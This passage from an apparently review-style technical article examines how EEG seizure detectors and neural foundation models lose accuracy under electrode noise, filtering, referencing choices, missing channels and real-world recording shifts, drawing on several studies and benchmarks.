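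Filtering also explains part of EventNet's poor result at a new hospital. Adding a 0.5–40 Hz filter in front of the unchanged detector raised its F1 on the Siena recordings from 0.46 to 0.61 and cut its false alarms by 41%. The same filter made almost no difference on the Temple recordings, where F1 was 0.71. It therefore closed more than half of the gap between the two hospitals. Extra filtering harmed detectors that already had a band-pass filter, lowering EEGNet's F1 on Siena by up to 0.26.

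For a given detector, the ranking of perturbations by harm is fairly stable across hospitals. Rankings on the Temple and Siena recordings correlated at 0.86 for EEGNet and 0.74 for EventNet, while rankings for different detectors on the Temple recordings correlated at 0.15 to 0.71. EEGWaveNet's rankings agreed less well across hospitals (0.42), but its clean F1 on Siena was only 0.08, so a floor effect hides most differences there.

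Mohammadi and Zarei also conclude that robustness was independent of clean accuracy, but their evidence for this is weaker. Clean F1 and the worst non-adversarial F1 had a rank correlation of 0.50 across the eight pairs, which are too few to rule out either no relationship or a strong one.

### How slow noise shrinks the EEG

Slow electrode noise was the most damaging non-adversarial perturbation for the Temple detectors that normalize their input. It simulates a poor or drying contact using random noise below about 1 Hz, independent in each channel, with a peak of 50, 100 or 200 µV.

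SeizureTransformer and EEGNet z-score each channel over the whole recording. Let σ_s be the standard deviation of the EEG and σ_n that of the noise. Because the two are independent, their variances add, and the detector divides by √(σ_s² + σ_n²) instead of σ_s. The EEG therefore reaches the network multiplied by a gain of

g = (1 + σ_n²/σ_s²)^(−1/2)

If the noise has three times the standard deviation of the EEG, g = 1/√10, or about 0.32. A 100 µV seizure wave then reaches the network with the amplitude of a 32 µV wave in a clean recording. A later filter can remove the noise but doesn't restore the EEG's amplitude. Both detectors raise an alarm only when the seizure probability passes a fixed threshold (0.8 for SeizureTransformer, 0.9 for EEGNet), so they can easily miss a seizure whose amplitude has been reduced.

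| Condition | SeizureTransformer: gain | Sensitivity | False alarms per day | EEGNet: gain | Sensitivity | False alarms per day |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Clean | 1 | 0.57 | 16.7 | 1 | 0.58 | 28.0 |
| Slow noise, 50 µV | 0.74 | 0.40 | 2.6 | 0.51 | 0.31 | 2.6 |
| Slow noise, 100 µV | 0.49 | 0.19 | 1.1 | 0.28 | 0.08 | 1.7 |
| Slow noise, 200 µV | 0.27 | 0.06 | 0.8 | 0.15 | 0.03 | 1.1 |
| Drift at 0.2 Hz, 50 µV | – | 0.53 | 3.2 | – | 0.58 | 28.2 |

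*Results on the Temple recordings, from Mohammadi and Zarei. Gains are medians over the channels of twelve recordings.*

#### The order of filtering and normalization

The last row of the table shows why the order of steps matters. EEGNet's pipeline filters out the 0.2 Hz drift before it calculates the standard deviation, and its results hardly changed. SeizureTransformer's pipeline calculates the standard deviation first. Its false alarms fell by four fifths, even though its filter removed the drift immediately afterwards. F1 rose from 0.62 to 0.67, so F1 alone would not reveal a problem.

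Filtering before normalization helps only if the filter removes the noise. EEGNet filters first, but its gains under slow noise were lower than SeizureTransformer's. One likely reason is that EEGNet's filter starts at 0.5 Hz, and a little over half of the noise power lies above that. Another likely reason is that it uses bipolar channels, and subtracting one electrode from another doubles the power of independent noise while cancelling some of the EEG that the two electrodes share.

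Mohammadi and Zarei suggest normalizing after filtering, using a measure of spread that is less sensitive to extreme values, or normalizing each short window separately. The last two should help with brief artifacts but would do little against the noise in this test, which lasts for the whole recording and would inflate the measured spread either way. A filter that starts at 1 Hz would remove most of the noise, but both detectors lost accuracy with such a filter in front of them, so they would probably need retraining with it.

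#### Shrinkage is only part of the cause

EventNet doesn't normalize at all, but its sensitivity still fell from 0.64 to 0.24 under 200 µV of slow noise. The noise must therefore do harm by reaching the network as well as through normalization.

The drift result suggests the same for SeizureTransformer. The drift, a 50 µV sine wave, has an RMS amplitude of 35 µV. Slow noise with a peak of 100 µV has an RMS amplitude of roughly 30 µV in a recording of average length, so the two should shrink the EEG by similar amounts. But sensitivity was 0.53 under drift and 0.19 under noise. The filter removes nearly all of the drift but lets through some of the noise above 0.5 Hz. Shrinkage may therefore explain most of the fall in false alarms but only a small part of the missed seizures. Multiplying clean EEG by the measured gains, without adding noise, would separate the effect of shrinkage from that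 of the noise that passes the filter.

### Silent failure, alarm flooding and late alarms

Mohammadi and Zarei define silent failure as a detector missing more seizures while also raising fewer false alarms. At 200 µV, SeizureTransformer's sensitivity fell from 0.57 to 0.06, its false alarms fell to 4% of their usual rate, and the share of its alarms that were correct rose from 0.69 to 0.83. To ward staff, the system would seem to have improved. Even at 50 µV, when it had lost almost a third of its detections, 91% of its alarms were correct.

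The opposite failure is a flood of false alarms. On the Siena recordings, white noise at 5 dB raised EventNet's false alarms 17-fold, from 7 a day to about 120. Staff would notice this quickly and probably switch the detector off. On the Temple recordings, the same noise raised false alarms at most 4.8-fold, so the size of the increase depends on the dataset as well as the detector.

A detector can also find a seizure too late. The F1 score hardly reflects such delays because it counts an alarm as correct if it overlaps the period from 30 seconds before the seizure to 60 seconds after it. Under 200 µV of slow noise, EEGNet's median delay rose by 24 seconds. However, the two medians come from different sets of seizures, because EEGNet found 196 in the clean recordings and only 10 in the noisy ones. The longest delay came from an adversarial change that raised SeizureTransformer's median from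 9 to 71 seconds. An extra minute is a fifth of the five minutes after which doctors treat a convulsive seizure as an emergency.

### Certainty can rise as detection fails

Silent failure would be less dangerous if the detector also became less certain, because the system could then alert staff. Mohammadi and Zarei used Monte Carlo dropout to test whether it does. This method runs a network several times on the same input, each time with a random part of the network switched off, and checks whether the answers agree.

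Certainty is |2φ − 1|, where φ is the share of the five runs that give a seizure probability of at least 0.8. It is 1 when all runs agree and falls towards 0 as the split between them approaches even. Only SeizureTransformer and EEGNet have the dropout layers that the method needs. Certainty fell in 13 of the 53 material losses in these two detectors, rose in 23 and did not change significantly in 17.

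Certainty rose mainly under noise, impulses and lost electrodes. At 200 µV of slow noise, SeizureTransformer's average certainty rose from 0.975 to 0.999. Part of this rise comes from how the score works. A detector that has stopped responding gets a nearly perfect score, because most of a recording contains no seizure and runs with probabilities of 0.1 and 0.7 both count as "no seizure". But certainty also rose by up to 0.07 during seizures.

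Certainty was more useful when filters caused the damage. With an extra 1–40 Hz filter, SeizureTransformer's certainty fell by 0.041 along with its F1. In eight other cases, certainty fell without a material loss of F1, which Mohammadi and Zarei call an early warning. These results are less secure than those on accuracy because the certainty scores come from ten patients per dataset, whereas the changes in F1 come from all patients. The ten Temple patients' recordings were also unusually difficult, with SeizureTransformer's clean F1 at 0.38 on them and 0.62 on the full set.

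An earlier study, *Evaluating Latent Space Robustness and Uncertainty of EEG-ML Models* (Wagh, Wei and colleagues, 2022), shows the same pattern. It tested a supervised encoder, a self-supervised encoder, and a simple encoder that measures power in seven frequency bands. One task was to tell normal from abnormal clinical EEG, scored by AUC, the chance that a model ranks a random abnormal recording above a random normal one. Under the strongest slow noise, the band-power encoder's AUC fell from 0.77 to 0.67, while the agreement between its dropout runs rose slightly, from 0.96 to 0.98. Only the strongest broadband noise lowered agreement noticeably.

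A separate check on the input may detect unfamiliar recordings better than the classifier's own certainty does. *OOD Detection for EEG-based Machine Learning in High-Risk Environments* (2026) finds that generative models, which learn what typical data look like, can recognise such recordings, while classifier-based methods better indicate the model's uncertainty. It recommends combining the two.

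### Noise before and after referencing

Širca and colleagues subtract the average of all channels before they add damage, and RobustSeiz perturbs Temple and Siena recordings that already have an average reference. In a real recording, noise enters earlier, at the electrode, so subtracting the average spreads it to the other channels.

Neither study measured how much noise would spread, but it can be calculated. Suppose one of 64 electrodes picks up noise with 100 times the amplitude of the EEG. The average then contains noise with 100/64, or about 1.6, times the EEG's amplitude, and subtracting it adds that much noise to each of the other 63 channels. Their signal-to-noise ratio is then about −3.9 dB, within the range where Širca and colleagues saw most models approach their minimum scores. All 63 channels also receive the same noise waveform, so a network that averages neighbouring electrodes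 could not cancel it.

The order of referencing and adding noise matters much less when the noise is moderate. If 17 of 64 channels have noise with twice the signal's power, as in a regional test at −3 dB, subtracting the average would add less than 1% of the signal's power to the remaining channels. If every electrode has independent noise of equal strength, subtracting the average slightly reduces it. The Širca study's results for added noise would therefore change little if the team had referenced after adding the noise. Its design mainly leaves out the case of one very bad electrode.

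Referencing to an average that includes a bad electrode adds that electrode's noise to all the other channels, and blanking the bad channel afterward leaves that noise in place. A pipeline can avoid this by finding the bad electrode before referencing and leaving it out of the average.

Zhou, Fu and colleagues (2026), in *Reference Coordinates, Output Perturbations, and Information Loss in EEG Decoding*, distinguish mathematically between noise at the electrodes and noise added after referencing. Let v be the voltages at the electrodes and M the matrix that turns them into referenced channels. Noise η at the electrodes gives M(v + η), so referencing transforms it together with the EEG. Noise ε that a researcher adds later gives Mv + ε. Zhou and colleagues used the second form for their stress test and point out that it does not reproduce the noise of a real recording.

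A network can be sensitive to the choice of EEG reference even when no noise has been added. In one study, EEGNet classified the same motor-imagery trials under six references, all of which preserve the voltage differences between electrodes. Averaged over pairs of references, its left-or-right decisions differed in 25%, 27% and 17% of trials on three datasets. Converting every version back to the average reference removed all of these differences without retraining.

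The conversion also helped when Zhou and colleagues added noise at 10 dB. On one dataset, it cut the disagreement between references from 25.0% to 12.5% and raised balanced accuracy from 0.665 to 0.702. Smoothing the signal across neighbouring electrodes reduced disagreement to about 10.7%. Two different noise samples under the same reference produced nearly as much disagreement (10.4%), so noise probably caused most of the remaining disagreement.

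### Features can change while decisions stay the same

Researchers can test whether an encoder is fragile, without labels, by comparing its features for clean and degraded versions of a recording. In image recognition, Liu and colleagues found that accuracy falls fairly steadily as features spread out, but the evidence from EEG is less clear.

Wagh and colleagues introduced a score for how much the feature vectors of clean and degraded recordings overlap. They put both sets of vectors in the same space, link each vector to its natural neighbours, and calculate the share of links that join a clean vector to a degraded one. The score is about 0.5 when the two sets overlap completely and 0 when they are fully separate. They applied four changes to the raw data before preprocessing: different filters, lower numerical precision, slow noise and broadband noise.

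The paper concludes that the score may help predict losses after deployment. The largest changes in features tended to come with the largest losses. The self-supervised encoder's features were also the most stable between the original hospital and a new one, and its AUC fell the least (from 0.77 to 0.72, compared with 0.92 to 0.72 for the supervised encoder).

The score is a poor guide to how much performance drops. The strongest broadband noise reduced the score to 0, but the supervised encoder's AUC fell only from 0.92 to 0.86, since features can shift a long way together without crossing the boundary between two classes. In age estimation, a second task, the same noise raised that encoder's average error from 9.5 to 14.1 years, while the band-power encoder's error fell slightly, from 15.6 to 14.7 years.

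#### Four foundation models with fewer channels

In *Representational and Functional Robustness to Electrode Montages in EEG Foundation Models* (September 2026), Steglich, Meyer zu Bexten and colleagues froze SingLEM, CBraMod, LUNA and REVE and trained a linear classifier on the features from one set of channels. They then tested the classifier on features from a smaller set, leaving out the missing channels instead of filling them with zeros.

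One task was to tell open from closed eyes in 100 people, with 128 channels reduced to 64 or 32. The other was to tell left-hand from right-hand motor imagery in 52 people, with 62 channels reduced to 32 or 16. Three of the models produce separate features for each channel, so the team averaged these within ten scalp regions to give the classifier the same number of values each time. LUNA already produces a fixed number of values.

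When a new classifier was trained for each set of channels, performance changed little. On the eyes task, SingLEM's AUC was 0.91 with 128 channels and 0.89 with 32. The smaller sets therefore still held most of the useful information, so any much larger loss with the original classifier had to come from the mismatch between training and test channels.

Feature stability did not predict these losses. With only ten channels left, CBraMod's features had a cosine similarity of about 0.5 to those from the full recording (1 means the vectors point in the same direction), compared with about 0.75 for the other models. Yet CBraMod was among the models whose accuracy fell least. LUNA's features stayed more similar, but it lost more accuracy on motor imagery. A plausible reason is that cosine similarity covers all the features, while a classifier depends on only some of them.

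### One encoder, two readouts

The most direct evidence on the readout comes from REVE. Steglich and colleagues gave the classifier either the regional averages or a single vector from REVE's own attention pooling, which uses a learned query to weight each patch. When channels were removed, accuracy with regional averages was among the most stable in the study, while accuracy with attention pooling fell the most, even on trials the classifier had been trained on.

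The encoder and its weights were identical, so the difference must come from the readout. Attention pooling divides its weight among the patches present, so its result changes when some are missing. Regional averaging always puts the average for the left motor area in the same positions in the classifier's input, however many electrodes contribute to it.

Steglich and colleagues caution that regional pooling is stabilizing by construction, so the good result is not evidence that REVE's encoder is robust. Attention pooling also differs from regional averaging in that it gives the classifier far fewer values and was less accurate even with every channel present (AUC 0.79 versus 0.91 on the eyes task). The reduced sets of channels were spread over the whole scalp, and regional averaging would have nothing to average in a region that lost all its electrodes.

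The readout can determine whether a model accepts input with missing channels. CBraMod's usual head does not accept such input, but with a readout that uses regional averages, the model ran on fewer channels and lost little accuracy.

The readout that works best on clean recordings may be one of the least flexible. Širca and colleagues compared several readouts on four tasks with the encoders frozen. Keeping each patch's features separate, instead of averaging them, gave the highest accuracy for all five models tested. NeuroRVQ reached 0.725 and REVE 0.711, close to EEGNet's 0.741. Repeating the averaged features until the head had as many weights did not produce the same gain, so the benefit came from the extra detail.

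A head that keeps all features separate can't run on fewer channels. Averaging features by region is a compromise, and on the eyes task it lowered REVE's AUC only slightly, from 0.93 to 0.91.

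## Tests on recordings that are degraded in reality

Almost all the tests described so far used software to degrade the signal. A natural test uses faults that arose during recording. It requires recordings of the same people doing the same task at two levels of signal quality, and a model trained only on the better recordings. No published study appears to have tested a frozen neural foundation model on such paired recordings. The closest evidence comes from wearable devices, hospitals absent from the training data, and implanted electrodes, where other factors change along with signal quality.

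### Paired recordings

Ideally, researchers make the good and poor recordings at the same time. The brain activity is then identical, so any drop in the model's score must come from the sensors. Experts can also label the good recording and use the same labels for the poor one.

However, two sensors can't occupy the same spot on the head, so they differ in position as well as signal quality. *A Direct Comparison of Simultaneously Recorded Scalp, Around-Ear, and In-Ear EEG* (2025) uses recordings of this kind to decode which speaker a listener is attending to. A model trained on the scalp channels could lose accuracy on the ear channels because their signal is weaker or because it wasn't trained on their positions. Training a second model on the ear channels would help separate the two causes, since its score would show how much information those channels hold.

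Wet and dry electrodes can sit side by side, which keeps the difference in position small. *Unsupervised domain transfer* (Ahangarkiasari, Damgaard and colleagues, 2026) cites a 2020 protocol for comparing the two types during sleep.

Recording the same people standing and then walking avoids the problem of position but creates others. In *WearBCI Dataset*, Liu, Jiang and colleagues (2026) recorded 36 people with eight dry electrodes while they sat still, made small movements such as nodding or typing, walked at 2, 3 and 4 km/h, and followed an indoor route. Participants mostly had no mental task, so a frozen model would have little to classify. The team also checked the electrodes before each type of session and repositioned any with high impedance, so the recordings contain many motion artifacts but little gradual deterioration.

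Brain activity itself also changes between sitting and walking. Liu and colleagues tested six noise-removal methods by measuring the distance between each cleaned spectrum and a reference recorded while the person sat with their eyes closed. With independent component analysis, a standard cleaning method, the distance rose from 16.1 for small movements to 31.5 for walking and 50.6 for the indoor route. Seated recordings of the same person differed by only 4.5. Even perfect cleaning would leave some distance, because people walk with their eyes open, which weakens the alpha rhythm.

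*IMU-Enhanced EEG Motion Artifact Removal with Fine-Tuned Large Brain Models* (2025) applies a pretrained model to EEG recorded during walking and slow running. But it fine-tunes the model to remove the motion artifacts, so it does not measure how much performance a frozen model would lose.

### Foundation models on wearable devices

*BrainCodes* (Avramidis, Tashev and Emmanouilidou, 2026) tests five foundation models on recordings from consumer-style hardware. One dataset has sleep recordings from electrodes in the ear, and two come from the Muse, a headband with four electrodes. The paper's own model, also called BrainCodes, reached a balanced accuracy of 0.525 on six-class sleep staging, ahead of REVE at 0.418. On three-class motor imagery with the headband, it reached 0.589, and CBraMod came second with 0.508.

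Avramidis and colleagues fine-tuned every model on the wearable recordings, which have no clean counterpart. The scores therefore measure how well each model can learn from a sparse, noisy signal, but not how much accuracy it would lose if the signal got worse after training.

Eye or muscle signals may have helped the models on the motor-imagery task, because the headband's electrodes are on the forehead and behind the ears, with none over the motor areas. The third dataset, on mental states, has only four participants, and its scores varied too much between test groups to rank the models.

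### NeuroAdapt-Bench

Lee and colleagues built NeuroAdapt-Bench to compare methods of test-time adaptation, which adjust a deployed model using unlabelled data. It covers four pretrained encoders and five datasets from different hospitals, populations and devices. For each dataset, the team froze the encoder, trained the same small classifier on labelled recordings, and tested it on other people from that dataset. The scores without adaptation are:

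| Dataset and task | Chance | CBraMod | TFM-Tokenizer | REVE-Base | REVE-Large |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| TUAB, normal or abnormal EEG | 0.500 | 0.749 | 0.761 | 0.801 | 0.810 |
| TUEV, six types of event | 0.167 | 0.378 | 0.369 | 0.454 | 0.494 |
| CHB-MIT, seizure detection | 0.500 | 0.500 | 0.534 | 0.552 | 0.608 |
| SleepEDF-78, five sleep stages | 0.200 | 0.514 | 0.564 | 0.622 | 0.651 |
| Ear-EEG, six sleep classes | 0.167 | 0.238 | 0.371 | 0.360 | 0.400 |

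*Balanced accuracy of frozen models, from Lee and colleagues.*

The encoders' pretraining data included TUAB and TUEV but, for most encoders, not the other three datasets. The table gives only mixed support for Lee and colleagues' conclusion that performance falls substantially on unseen datasets. REVE-Large scored 39% of the way from chance to perfect on TUEV, which was in its pretraining data, and 56% of the way on SleepEDF-78, which was not. The tasks also differ in difficulty, so a lower score on an unseen dataset could reflect a harder task rather than unfamiliar data.

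The scores on CHB-MIT are low partly because of the decision threshold. CBraMod's balanced accuracy was exactly at chance, but its AUC was 0.750. It therefore ranked seizure windows above other windows fairly well, but rarely or never labelled a window as a seizure.

#### Which shifts involve signal quality

The TUAB and TUEV tests differ from the pretraining data only in their patients. CHB-MIT also comes from a different hospital and has mostly young patients, while SleepEDF-78 adds a different task and has only two channels. These recordings may be better or worse than those used for pretraining, but the benchmark does not measure their quality.

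Ear-EEG is the only case where the signal is clearly weaker. REVE-Large's score on the ear recordings was only 28% of the way from chance to perfect, half as far as on SleepEDF-78. But the ear dataset also has different electrode positions, an extra class and only 10 people, compared with 78 in SleepEDF-78.

The classifier and its training also matter. Avramidis and colleagues also trained classifiers on frozen encoders with the same ear dataset. CBraMod scored higher than REVE-Base in their test (0.400 versus 0.335) but lower in NeuroAdapt-Bench (0.238 versus 0.360), although the sensors were the same in both studies.

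#### Why adaptation often did harm

| Dataset | Tent | SHOT | T3A |
|---|---|---|---|
| TUAB | −20.8 | −13.4 | −1.7 |
| TUEV | −19.3 | −10.5 | +5.3 |
| CHB-MIT | −2.0 | +0.2 | +11.1 |
| SleepEDF-78 | −18.2 | −26.1 | −1.5 |
| Ear-EEG | −2.9 | −3.8 | +2.6 |

*Change in balanced accuracy compared with no adaptation, in percentage points, averaged over the four models from the results of Lee and colleagues.*

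Tent and SHOT, which use gradients to change the network's weights, seriously harmed performance on three of the five datasets. Tent adjusts the network to make more confident predictions, but a network can become confident by giving the same answer every time. This may have happened to CBraMod, whose balanced accuracy after Tent was within 0.2 points of chance on TUAB, TUEV and SleepEDF-78. Tent also keeps its changes from one batch to the next, so errors can build up.

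To prevent this collapse, SHOT rewards predictions that are spread evenly over the classes. This suits clinical EEG poorly because seizures and some sleep stages are rare. On CHB-MIT, SHOT barely changed REVE-Base's balanced accuracy, but the area under its precision–recall curve dropped from 0.318 to 0.031. This area falls when false alarms outnumber real detections.

T3A needs no gradients and doesn't change the encoder, so a bad update can't damage the features. Lee and colleagues recommend this kind of method as the more stable choice.

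However, T3A's gains are smaller than they look. Its largest was on CHB-MIT, where REVE-Base's balanced accuracy rose from 0.552 to 0.741, but AUC rose by only 0.011, so the model had hardly become better at telling seizures from other activity. Lowering the decision threshold might have improved balanced accuracy about as much. On TUEV, T3A raised the average balanced accuracy of all four models but lowered their Cohen's kappa by 0.08 to 0.18. It probably shifted predictions from common classes to rare ones, which tends to raise balanced accuracy.

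The benchmark used one learning rate for each gradient-based method, and larger batches generally reduced the harm, so other settings might do better. The results are a reason not to use these methods unchanged on EEG, but they don't rule out gradient-based adaptation altogether.

### The SzCORE seizure challenge

*Quantifying the Generalization Gap in Seizure Detection* (Dan, Shahbazinia and colleagues, 2025) reports a much larger test of seizure detectors on unseen clinical recordings. The test covered 28 finished detectors submitted to the SzCORE challenge. It used 4,360 hours of private recordings from 65 patients at a Danish epilepsy centre, in which three experts had marked 398 seizures.

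The winner, SeizureTransformer, had the best F1 score, 0.32. It detected 37% of the seizures and raised 1.34 false alarms a day. Nearly all the developers had reported much higher scores on data they had chosen themselves.

The challenge also included three of the detectors that Mohammadi and Zarei tested, possibly in different versions. SeizureTransformer's F1 was 0.62 on the clean Temple recordings and 0.32 in the challenge. EventNet's F1 fell from 0.71 to 0.14, and EEGWaveNet's from 0.36 to 0.02.

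Dan and colleagues suggest that the Danish recordings contain a harder mix of signals and artifacts than public datasets because they include children and come partly from portable equipment that lets patients move around. This is plausible, but several other factors also lowered the scores.

**Short seizures.** The median duration was 48 seconds for seizures that fewer than a quarter of the detectors found, and 118 seconds for seizures that more than three quarters found.

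For 15 of the 65 patients, the five best detectors all scored zero. Dan and colleagues attribute this to seizure patterns that none of the detectors had learned to recognise.

**Alarm thresholds.** One team submitted the same detector with three thresholds. Its sensitivity ranged from 0.30 to 0.56, its false alarms from 2 to 13 a day, and its F1 from 0.22 to 0.27.

The patients had few seizures, about 2.2 a day on average. At that frequency, the winner's sensitivity and false-alarm rate give about 0.8 correct alarms a day and a pooled F1 of roughly 0.37. If seizures were five times as frequent and nothing else changed, F1 would rise to about 0.50. The official score is lower than 0.37 because it averages over patients and counts precision as zero for any patient without an alarm.

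For 91% of the false alarms, fewer than a quarter of the detectors agreed. Dan and colleagues conclude that most false alarms come from the quirks of individual detectors rather than from artifacts that mislead them all. But artifacts could still be the cause, since RobustSeiz showed that different detectors are vulnerable to different faults.

Movement doesn't seem to be the main reason for missed seizures. Patients move more by day, but hard-to-detect seizures were only slightly more likely than easy ones to occur in the daytime (78% versus 72%). A more direct check would be to measure signal quality throughout each recording and compare a detector's results between hours of good and bad signal in the same patient.

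### Adapting a sleep model to distorted signals

Ahangarkiasari and colleagues tested the same method on synthetic and real changes, which makes their study useful. They started with U-Sleep, a supervised network that stages sleep from one EEG channel and one eye-movement channel, and distorted 3,931 recordings from public datasets. They used U-Sleep's own output on the clean recordings as labels, so Cohen's kappa measures how far each distortion changed that output.

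Their method relies on sleep stages having a typical order and duration. A second network learns to distinguish the staging of clean nights from that of distorted nights. U-Sleep's encoder then learns to produce staging for distorted nights that the second network classifies as clean. The method needs no labels for the distorted recordings, but it changes the encoder's weights.

| Distortion | Kappa, frozen model | Kappa, after fine-tuning |
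|---|---|---|
| White noise replaces the EEG channel | 0.23 | 0.42 |
| White noise replaces the eye channel | 0.02 | 0.18 |
| Amplifier overload, 20 spikes a second | 0.30 | 0.41 |
| Filter that keeps 1–20 Hz | 0.68 | 0.71 |
| Filter that keeps 5–20 Hz | 0.36 | 0.52 |
| Filter that keeps 10–20 Hz | 0.27 | 0.42 |

*Results on synthetic distortions, from Ahangarkiasari and colleagues.*

Fine-tuning helped with every distortion, although models that had labels or ignored the noisy channel did better. The paper gives the largest gain as 0.29, but the scores it reports for that case, 0.23 and 0.42, differ by only 0.19.

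With white noise, the gain from fine-tuning depended on preprocessing. The team had filtered and scaled the recordings before adding the distortions. When they filtered and scaled them again afterwards, as a working pipeline would, white noise did less harm and fine-tuning no longer helped. They think the main problem had been the noise's large amplitude.

Fine-tuning also brought no significant benefit on a real sleep dataset of 120 recordings. Ahangarkiasari and colleagues think this is most likely because the dataset was too small, since their method needed several thousand recordings to work well on synthetic distortions. They add that the real differences may have been more complex than the synthetic ones. Repeating a synthetic test with only 120 recordings would show whether the small number of recordings alone explains the failure.

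### Implanted electrodes

Electrodes implanted in the brain pick up spikes, the brief electrical pulses of individual nerve cells. A unit is a cell, or small group of cells, that researchers can pick out in the recording. A decoder learns how these units' firing relates to movement, for example to control a robotic arm. Over days and months, the electrodes shift, the tissue around them changes, and some units vanish while others appear. The remaining units may also change their tuning, meaning the movements for which they fire most.

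#### Changes in real recordings

*SPINT* (Le, Fang and colleagues, 2025) tested decoders on later recording days from two monkeys and one person. It used FALCON, a public benchmark that provides several days of recordings for training and keeps other days for testing. Scores are in R², where 1 is perfect and 0 is no better than always predicting the average movement.

| Decoder | Data used from the new days | Monkey, reaching | Monkey, fingers | Person, arm control |
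|---|---|---|---|---|
| Linear filter, frozen | None | 0.34 | 0.06 | 0.16 |
| Recurrent network, frozen | None | −0.60 | −0.07 | 0.09 |
| SPINT | Unlabelled trials | 0.66 | 0.26 | 0.29 |
| NDT2 | A few labelled trials | 0.59 | 0.43 | 0.52 |
| Linear filter, trained on the new days | Many labelled trials | 0.53 | 0.26 | 0.21 |
| Recurrent network, trained on the new days | Many labelled trials | 0.75 | 0.56 | 0.44 |

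*Average R² on later days, from Le and colleagues.*

These changes are real, and neither frozen decoder was adapted to them. The recurrent network did worse than a constant guess for both monkeys. But the same kind of network reached 0.75 and 0.56 when trained on the new days, so those recordings still contained plenty of information about movement. Most of the loss came from a mismatch between the old decoder and the new units, not from a poorer signal. EEG studies rarely include a retrained model for comparison.

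SPINT nearly meets the inference-only criterion. It treats the units as an unordered set and infers each unit's role from a short sample of its activity on the new day, with fixed weights and no labels. For the reaching monkey, a single trial was almost enough. However, SPINT's output depends on earlier trials as well as the current one, so it is not strictly frozen. It is also not a foundation model, since its developers trained it separately for each subject on four to six days of data.

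Larger pretrained models usually need more adaptation to new sessions. POYO, NDT2 and NDT3 learned from spike recordings across many sessions, but Le and colleagues say that all three must update parameters to identify the units in a new one. *RPNT* (Fang, Canfield and colleagues, 2026) describes NDT3 as showing some ability without such training, but its own comparison on new sessions includes the pretrained models only after fine-tuning. Fine-tuned POYO reached an R² of 0.961 on new sessions from a monkey in its pretraining data, and 0.759 on a new monkey doing a different task. These scores don't show how well it would work with frozen weights.

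#### Simulated losses

Le and colleagues also removed units at random from the later recordings. With 20% of the units left, SPINT's R² for the reaching monkey fell from 0.66 to 0.52. Its training had prepared it for this, because the developers had dropped a random share of the units, from none to all, at each step.

In *Spiking Neural Network Decoders of Finger Forces from High-Density Intramuscular Microelectrode Arrays*, Baracat, Grison and colleagues (2025) ran a clear inference-only test on small decoders that are not foundation models. They recorded from electrodes in the forearm muscles of two men, trained the decoders to estimate each finger's force, then randomly deleted spikes without retraining. The table gives one participant's errors as a percentage of maximum force.

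| Decoder | Error, all spikes | Error, half the spikes deleted |
|---|---|---|
| Linear regression | 1.73 | 3.53 |
| Network without a spiking layer | 1.74 | 3.22 |
| Network with a spiking layer | 1.84 | 2.81 |

*From Baracat and colleagues.*

The network with a spiking layer started with the largest error and ended with the smallest. Its artificial neurons fire only when their input passes a threshold, which Baracat and colleagues expected to filter out small disturbances. Linear regression has no such threshold. Deleting half the spikes halves its inputs and shrinks its force estimates towards a constant, so rescaling the inputs might recover much of the lost accuracy. Real faults are often less uniform, because a whole unit can disappear while the others stay intact.

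Nallani and Shah (2026), in *Dual-Timescale Hebbian Accumulators for Online Spiking Neural Network Decoding*, simulated more drastic faults in an artificial population of 96 neurons that controlled a cursor. They changed the preferred directions of 90% of the neurons, distorted their firing rates, or silenced them. The time two frozen networks needed to reach a target rose from less than 0.3 seconds to more than 1.5 seconds. A decoder that kept learning recovered within 15 to 20 reaches, but it had to be given the correct movement at every step, which a paralysed user can't directly provide.

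## From a synthetic test to a claim about use

An engineer choosing between two neural foundation models might argue as follows: model A lost less accuracy than model B in an inference-only test, so A will cope better with poor signals in use. The argument needs six premises:

1. The perturbation resembles the real fault.
2. Its severities match those that occur in use.
3. Faults come singly and stay constant.
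4. The person's brain activity and the correct labels don't change when the signal gets worse.
5. The deployed system doesn't reject bad segments, repair channels or recalibrate.
6. The clean recordings are clean.

None of the six premises holds completely. A false premise makes the test too harsh or too lenient, but this error matters most when it affects A and B differently, because a test that is equally harsh on both can still rank them correctly.

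### Noise that differs from the real fault

Širca and colleagues added independent noise to each channel, but most biological noise is correlated across channels because electric fields spread through the head (volume conduction). *Diffusion Inverse Filtering* explains that neighbouring channels can therefore look synchronised even when they are functionally unrelated.

Some faults produce nearly independent noise in each channel. When gel dries, for example, each contact dries at its own rate and adds its own noise, so the test is reasonable for that fault. When channels share noise, the test can overestimate or underestimate robustness, as a thought experiment shows.

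Suppose that models A and B are equally accurate on clean recordings. A averages four electrodes over the brain area that matters for the task. B takes one of those four and subtracts a distant electrode. The four electrodes all carry the same brain signal, with a power of 1, and the distant one carries none of it. Now add noise with power σ² to every electrode, and let r be the correlation between the noise in any two of them. The noise power that remains is:

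A: σ²(1 + 3r)/4

B: 2σ²(1 − r)

| Correlation of the noise (r) | A: SNR after averaging | B: SNR after subtraction |
|---|---|---|
| 0 (independent) | +1.0 dB | −8.0 dB |
| 0.5 | −3.0 dB | −5.0 dB |
| 0.64 | −3.6 dB | −3.6 dB |
| 0.9 | −4.7 dB | +2.0 dB |
| 1 (identical) | −5.0 dB | No noise left |

*Calculated for noise at −5 dB in each task electrode.*

When noise is independent across channels, model A, which averages them, beats the model that subtracts them by 9 dB. When the noise is identical in every channel, as when a reference electrode comes loose, subtraction removes all of it, while averaging leaves it unchanged. The models swap ranks when the noise correlation between channels, r, is 7/11, or about 0.64. A test with independent noise therefore overstates the robustness of models that average channels and understates that of models that subtract them.

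BrainOmni's compression of channels may work partly like A, but its learned weights can also subtract channels, so the table doesn't predict its results. If an earlier step in the pipeline subtracts the average of all channels, noise that is identical across channels disappears before either model receives the recording.

Not all real noise is strongly correlated. *EEG Single-Trial Detection of Gait Speed Changes during Treadmill Walk* compared people standing still, walking at a constant speed and changing speed. The average correlation between channels was similar in all three conditions, so researchers should measure r for a given fault instead of assuming that movement raises it towards 1.

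Robustness tests could also use recorded artifacts instead of artificial noise. *Neuroimaging of Human Balance Control*, a systematic review, describes two studies in which people walked on a treadmill with a silicone swim cap between scalp and electrodes. The cap blocked the brain signal, so the electrodes picked up only movement artifact. Adding such recordings to clean EEG would preserve the artifact's real pattern across the scalp, and the labels would stay valid. Several recordings would be needed, because the artifact varied with walking speed, electrode position and person.

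Širca and colleagues also list eye movements, muscle activity and electrodes that shift or rotate among the faults they did not test. Without them, the test is too lenient as an overall check. A shifted electrode, for example, may record a good signal from the wrong place, and a model's losses under noise are a poor guide to how it would handle that shift.

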